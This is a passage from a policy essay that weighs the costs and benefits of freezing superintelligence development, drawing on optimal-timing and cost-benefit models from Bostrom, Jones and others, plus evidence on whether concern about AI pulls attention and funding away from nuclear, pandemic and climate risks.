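Bostrom assumes that it could. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when:

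(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching. A freeze is a delay, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant. In it, safety research steadily reduces the risk of a launch while people continue to die. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in the launch risk outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. The best delay, in years, is:

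delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

- p is the risk if the launch happened today
- r is the rate at which research reduces that risk
- m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent
- n is the death rate afterwards, 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

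| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless at most levels of risk if research is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast. The longest delays are justified when research moves at a moderate pace and the initial risk is high.

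In Bostrom's model, the best delay also depends on how people value future years. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 8 months. It lengthens to 2.6 years if people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already expect many, the best delay is 1.1 years.

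The death rate matters more than any of these. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent by turning an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk. But a short wait should be judged by how many people die during it, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the population a year. With that rate, the formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's preference for short delays depends heavily on a death rate about three times too high for the next decade.

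The ten-year freeze in the break-even model starts from a lower risk, 10 per cent, which falls by about 7 per cent a year. The best choice is to launch at once if we use Bostrom's death rate, or to wait a little over a year if we use the actual rate. So on his assumptions about medicine, a ten-year freeze is hard to justify at a 10 per cent risk, even if it is certain to hold.

### When to pause

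Bostrom would prefer a pause that comes late, once a system capable of superintelligence exists, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. He expects rapid safety progress over the first weeks or months, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In his scenarios, the best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some it is better to speed up beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

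*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows why long pauses give less safety per month. In its model of a single AI laboratory, an extra month is worthwhile if what the laboratory learns protects later development by more than the month adds in exposure to danger. The useful length of a pause of d months is:

effective months = (1 − e^(−k × d)) / k

k is the monthly rate at which learning reduces the danger. If k is 10 per cent, a one-year pause counts for about 7 effective months and a two-year pause only about 9.

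In both models, the best time to pause is when researchers can learn most. MIRI would object that by then the dangerous system already exists, and someone might steal it, release it or lose control of it during the tests. A late pause also requires developers to recognise the right moment and governments to act within weeks. An early freeze gives up some learning in exchange for a wider safety margin.

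Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push AI into military programmes, with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be explosive. In the break-even model, each of these raises the risk after a failure.

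Other dangers on his list arise even if the pause holds. The authorities that enforce it could become oppressive, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks a leading company avoids most of these problems if it uses its lead to pause and work on safety, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts today's leads at only a few months. An international prohibition could last much longer and, with good verification, would avoid some of the dangers of a national ban, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He looks more favourably on the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

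He does not draw a policy recommendation from the models alone, and he acknowledges that they leave out important considerations.

### Who counts

Bostrom's largest omission is future generations. He counts only people alive today and leaves the wider view for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this choice reckless, especially from someone whose earlier writing did much to make the far future a moral concern. In 2003, Bostrom himself showed that if future people counted, even very long delays could be justified if the delays lowered the risk of extinction.

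Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive and eventually build superintelligence safely. Ordinary deaths no longer affect the timing, because humanity survives them, and the only reason not to wait is the chance that something else causes extinction first. In the break-even model, that chance is 1 percentage point per decade, or about 0.1 per cent a year. If the AI risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every ten years, the best delay is about 28 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 1.4 per cent. With the same AI risk and rate of research, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is zero.

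Few people hold either view in pure form. Governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations, which is the best defence of Bostrom's approach. But most people would also think it a great loss if there were no future generations. Even modest concern for them would make the best delay longer.

A related objection is that life expectancy ignores how the deaths are distributed. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the certain killing. Yet it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about the future should like the gamble even less. The objection doesn't refute Bostrom's claim, which is only that the gamble raises life expectancy, but it shows that life expectancy is a poor guide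 to whether the gamble is acceptable.

Häggström also complains that the analysis ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom does not address whether they need such consent.

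A freeze, like a launch, would be imposed on some people without their consent. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A long freeze would harm them, yet younger and healthier people might be happy to vote for it. Still, a launch that goes wrong is a larger imposition, because it kills everyone, including the people who objected to it.

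### How much risk is growth worth?

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the benefit of longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones separates longer life from the other main benefit, greater wealth. He asks what one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. At about 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and at 2 or more, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in Jones's model.

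| Risk aversion | Faster growth only (%) | Infinite consumption at once (%) | Faster growth and half the death rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35 | 93 | 57 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 |

Jones considers values above 1 more plausible. At those values, no amount of wealth from AI justifies a 10 per cent risk on its own. Longer life might justify it, because it directly offsets the risk of death and does not lose value the way extra consumption does.

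If AI makes people richer without extending their lives, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples, because every later generation would live longer.

That result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Future generations would get the same longer lives if a safer superintelligence arrived ten years later. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. His figures are therefore most useful as an argument against a permanent ban, and less useful for judging a freeze of ten or twenty years.

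### What is safety worth in money?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in risk. By that measure, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

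His rule for the share of income to spend, s, is:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls for each 1 per cent rise in spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 for the value of life give 1.8 per cent.

In the full model, the best level of spending is higher, at 15.8 per cent of output every year, which lowers the risk over ten years from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This main case assumes that safety work could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. It also places no value on future generations. If they count even modestly, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of output.

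Nobody knows how much safety such spending would buy, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

In the break-even model, a freeze with a 70 per cent chance of holding and a 15 per cent risk after failure cuts the total risk from 10 to 9 per cent. Using the same values, that reduction is worth about $100,000 per American, or $10,000 a year for ten years. A freeze that cost the average American less than this in lost growth and poorer health care would pass the test. With a 60 per cent chance of holding, the freeze would be worth nothing.

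### Working on several threats

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a programme to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The American government would develop protective equipment and prototype vaccines, monitor waste water for new diseases, take nuclear missiles off high alert and fund research on AI safety. They estimate that the programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

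They think the programme would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount of 7 per cent a year for ten years.

The weak point is their assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of the world and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The programme would still break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. Their best estimate is 0.5, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

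More than nine-tenths of the itemised spending is for biology, and that part can be justified without the judgement. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If the measures lowered the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 to 0.8 per cent, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they are expected to cost.

The programme would also do less harm than a freeze if it failed. A vaccine project that achieves nothing loses the country some money and leaves the risk about where it was, while a freeze that goes wrong can leave the world in more danger than before. But the programme would do much less about superintelligence, because it includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Anyone who thinks the AI risk is near 10 per cent would want more than this, whether or not they supported a freeze.

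Shulman and Thornley would not ask governments to demand extreme sacrifices for the sake of future generations. They expect voters to reject such policies, including regulation so cautious that it denies living people new medicines. A freeze would also need voters' support, and its advocates could win that most easily by emphasizing the danger AI poses to people alive now.

### Could faster growth be safer?

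Some economists doubt that slowing down reduces risk at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the idea that each level of technology carries a certain yearly risk. The total risk is then the sum, over all levels, of:

yearly risk at that level × years spent there

Suppose humanity has to pass through 50 years of dangerous technology, with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, before it reaches safety. The total risk is about 4.9 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 2.5 per cent. Stopping permanently at a dangerous level of technology would eventually make a catastrophe certain.

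Growth could also help by making people willing to spend more on safety, because as they get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. With sensible policy, the yearly risk would first rise and then fall. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulations, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

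The argument is good against a general halt to technology, but a freeze on frontier AI is much narrower. The result applies to faster progress in all technologies, which would bring vaccines and disease monitoring sooner as well as the dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that speeding up only some technologies can have the opposite effect. They also assume that governments respond well to danger, and they do not oppose regulating risky technologies.

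The effect of a delay also depends on the kind of risk. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, so getting past that period sooner reduces the total risk. Superintelligence may be most dangerous when someone first builds it. Delay helps if it gives researchers time to make that step safer, but it doesn't change the risk if the step is equally dangerous whenever it happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can raise or lower the total risk from steps of this kind.

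Both kinds appear in the break-even model. The 1 point is the danger of staying in the present state for ten more years, and the fall from 10 to 5 per cent is the gain from a safer transition. If that danger were 5 points a decade, a freeze would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to hold.

### Why the threats have to be judged together

*Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that adopting several policies together may be a mistake even if the benefit of each, assessed separately, exceeds its cost. A government that finds a freeze, a vaccine programme and a climate policy each worthwhile on its own may therefore be wrong to adopt all three.

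In an example with invented numbers, two threats are equally bad, and people would permanently give up 50 per cent of their consumption to remove either one while the other remained. Once one is gone, they expect a richer future and have less reason to give up present consumption for it. With a risk aversion of 2, they would give up only a third of what they had left to remove the second. Removing each threat costs 40 per cent of consumption, so paying to remove both leaves 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the original amount.

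| Threats removed | Benefit, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption left | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| one | 2 | 60% | 1.20 |
| both | 3 | 36% | 1.08 |

Each policy looks worthwhile by itself, but removing both threats is only as good as an 8 per cent rise in consumption, compared with 20 per cent for removing one.

Threats to life can interact in the opposite direction, since preventing extinction by AI is worth more if nuclear war is unlikely to kill the same people soon afterwards. Halving a 10 per cent AI risk raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points if there is no other danger, but by 4.5 points if other dangers pose a separate 10 per cent risk.

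Paying for several policies at once is hardly a problem when each is cheap. If removing each of two threats is worth 1 per cent of consumption, removing both is worth 1.98 per cent. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14 per cent of American output, so a government could fund it without giving up much else. But if a freeze sacrificed a large part of future growth, governments would have to judge its value after allowing for the cheaper protections they could buy first.

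## Does concern about one threat take from the others?

A campaign for a freeze might draw money, public concern, skilled people, or governments' time and goodwill away from work on other dangers. A shortage of one of these doesn't imply a shortage of the others. For example, voters can worry about five threats at once even if their leaders have time to negotiate over only two.

### Public concern

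The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more afraid of one threat makes them less afraid of others. If that is right, warnings about superintelligence could reduce support for campaigns against nuclear weapons or climate change. Covid-19 was a good test of the idea because it suddenly gave people a large new worry.

Worry about the climate mostly held up during the Covid-19 pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*). On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues found that across 28 European countries, people who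 feared Covid-19 more also worried more about the climate (*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*). Climate worry did fall in a Norwegian panel of almost 8,000 people, but *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022) describes the fall as small.

Attention to climate change fell much more than worry about it. The share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent once the pandemic began. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes another team's analysis of nearly 19 million tweets,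 which found that people tweeted less about climate change, and with less fear, as Covid-19 cases rose. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that this effect weakened in 2021 and 2022.

A severe crisis might even make people worry more about other threats. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those who reported the least impact. But the survey asked each person only once, and an anxious person might report both a greater impact from the war and more worry about the weather.

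Support for a policy may depend more on people's attention to a threat than on how much they worry about it. In April 2022 researchers asked people in 17 European countries whether they supported fuel taxes. About 28 per cent did with no reminder of a crisis, and 40 per cent did after a sentence about climate change. When the sentence also mentioned Covid-19 or Russia's military aggression, support was only about 30 per cent. People can apparently stay worried about a threat and still become less willing to pay for a remedy, although supporting a tax in a survey is not the same as voting for it.

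### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

The best direct test for AI concerns a narrower complaint, that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

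Reading headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which they still rated as more likely than catastrophe. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

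This is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't reduce concern about other threats in the next few minutes, but it can't show what years of coverage would do. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without giving anything up, whereas a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the rest. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accordingly treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question.

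The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch thinks concern about extinction has already distracted institutions from present harms. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), cites the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and a fellow it placed with a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

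Opinion polls can't answer the question either. Gallup found in 2025 that three in four adults worldwide considered climate change a serious threat, the highest share since its poll began in 2019. The same year, Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* reported falling concern about climate change and infectious disease in the 25 countries it covered. Neither result shows whether AI contributed to the change.

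### Money and people

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 private funders of AI safety. The listed amounts total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some grants appear twice. More than half of the 2026 total is the budget of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for catastrophic risks of all kinds.

Private funders give far less to nuclear security than to AI safety. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that quotes a database of grants, puts the nuclear total at $84 million in 2018 and $27 million in 2021. The largest nuclear funder, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, has given about $180 million since 1983, less than a third of what AI safety received in 2025 alone.

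Governments pay for most pandemic preparedness. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on it, including $10.5 billion in new international funding. The American government spends billions a year to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Comparing only private grants therefore understates the funding for these older causes.

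When the MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work, its staff did not give AI as a reason. The foundation had supplied, by its own estimate, about 45 per cent of private funding for independent groups working on nuclear issues. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote that they "did not see a line of sight" to the programme's goals in the time available, and they didn't mention AI. Four years later, according to the foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, it joined nine other foundations in a five-year AI initiative. That money is for addressing AI's effects on work, education and democracy, among other things, rather than for preventing extinction.

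The totals also suggest that AI safety grew mostly on new money. Nuclear funding began to fall in 2019, two years before MacArthur's announcement. Even if every dollar it lost between 2018 and 2021 had gone to AI safety, that would be only a tenth of AI safety's 2025 total. Some funders support both causes, including Longview Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety. Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap in nuclear funding of about $5 million a year, after counting Longview and other new nuclear funders.

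There is better evidence of a shift within a single fund. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, gave about 86 per cent of its 2025 money to AI, 7 per cent to biosecurity and less than 1 per cent to other global catastrophic risks. The author's impression is that nuclear risk once had a larger share, and that many organisations the fund had supported for other work have recently switched to AI. This is only one person's impression. Still, even if AI safety funding grew entirely from new money, it could draw experienced people away from other fields.

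Money can also flow from AI to other causes. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy work might affect. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

### The time and goodwill of governments

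The United States and China have never made a chip agreement, so there is no direct evidence of how one would affect nuclear arms control, only precedents and guesses based on them.

A dispute over one issue can halt talks on others. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute over chip inspections could plausibly halt talks on other threats too.

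But governments can negotiate about several weapons at once. In the spring of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, an interim agreement on nuclear missiles and the Biological Weapons Convention, all within about seven weeks. Inspection skills have also carried over from one treaty to another. The agency the US government created in 1988 to carry out inspections under a treaty on medium-range missiles later did the same for treaties on long-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

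One case suggests that talks on AI can help when nuclear talks have stalled. In November 2024, four months after China suspended nuclear arms control talks, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was modest, included no inspections, and did not restart the suspended talks.

A freeze might compete with arms control, though this is conjecture. The two might share few inspectors, since one requires expertise in data centres and the other in warheads, but they would share more of the senior diplomats, intelligence analysts and treaty lawyers. Concessions are probably the scarcest resource. If Washington relaxed its export controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, it could not offer the same concession again for limits on China's nuclear arsenal. American treaties also need the support of two-thirds of the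 Senate, and senators who had reluctantly accepted one deal with China might refuse another. Small steps such as hotlines would require few concessions and might build trust, while a freeze as demanding as MIRI's would be much more likely to compete with a nuclear treaty.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

If effort is scarce, the largest threat doesn't automatically deserve more of it. The next unit should go where it prevents the most harm:

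lives saved = expected deaths × share of the risk that the next unit removes

The table uses invented numbers for the next $100 million. The larger threat causes ten times as many expected deaths as the smaller one.

| Threat | Expected deaths | Share of risk removed (%) | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 400 million | 0.001 | 4,000 |
| Smaller, if easy to reduce | 40 million | 0.05 | 20,000 |
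| Smaller, if hard to reduce | 40 million | 0.005 | 2,000 |

Spending on the smaller threat saves more lives only if the money removes more than ten times as large a share of its risk as it would of the larger threat's. This is the case when the smaller threat is easy to reduce, and spending there then saves five times as many lives. When it is hard to reduce, the money is better spent on the larger threat, even though it removes a smaller share of that risk.

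The best choice can change as spending grows, because funders usually support the best projects first. Suppose the first $100 million spent on the smaller, easier threat saves 20,000 lives, the second 8,000 and the third 2,000. A funder with $300 million should then spend $200 million on that threat and $100 million on the larger one. The neglect objection is strongest in this form, because even someone who considers AI the greatest danger might find that the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

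There are some hints about where additional money would go. In 2025 Carnegie, Longview and other donors started a fund for nuclear risk with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Its first round awarded $5.4 million, less than a tenth of the more than $68 million that promising projects requested, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

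In AI safety, by contrast, Coefficient Giving is advertising for people to found new organisations and offering some of them more than $20 million, which suggests that good projects are scarcer than money. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, expects that the field may soon receive much more money and asks how much it could use well. This favours nuclear work for a small donor who considers the two risks similar in size, but it would not persuade someone who thinks AI is a hundred times more dangerous.

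This method works best for small steps, and a freeze is a large one. A treaty signed only by the United States might do harm, but it could become effective if China signed too. The value of working for a freeze therefore depends on how much that work raises the chance of reaching the whole agreement. A policy this large would also change the value of other policies, so Martin and Pindyck's warning against judging each one separately applies.

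### Measures that serve several threats

A measure that reduces several risks can save more lives than the best measure against any one of them. In the case above where the smaller threat is hard to reduce, suppose $100 million could instead remove 0.0008 per cent of the larger risk and 0.004 per cent of the smaller one. It would save 3,200 + 1,600 = 4,800 lives, more than either specialised project.

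Some measures reduce more than one risk. Better air filters in schools, hospitals and offices would slow any airborne disease, whatever its origin. Food stockpiles and cold-tolerant crops would help after a nuclear war or a very large volcanic eruption, and the stockpiles would also help if heat and drought ruined several harvests at once. Protecting nuclear command networks from intruders, whether foreign spies or AI agents, would make an accidental launch less likely. The communication channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 might serve a similar purpose, if its staff can quickly reach the officials responsible for nuclear forces.

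Estimates of how much each would reduce the risk rest mostly on judgement. Air filters are probably the easiest to justify, because they would also prevent ordinary infections every winter. Like other defences, all four would do little against an escaped superintelligence.
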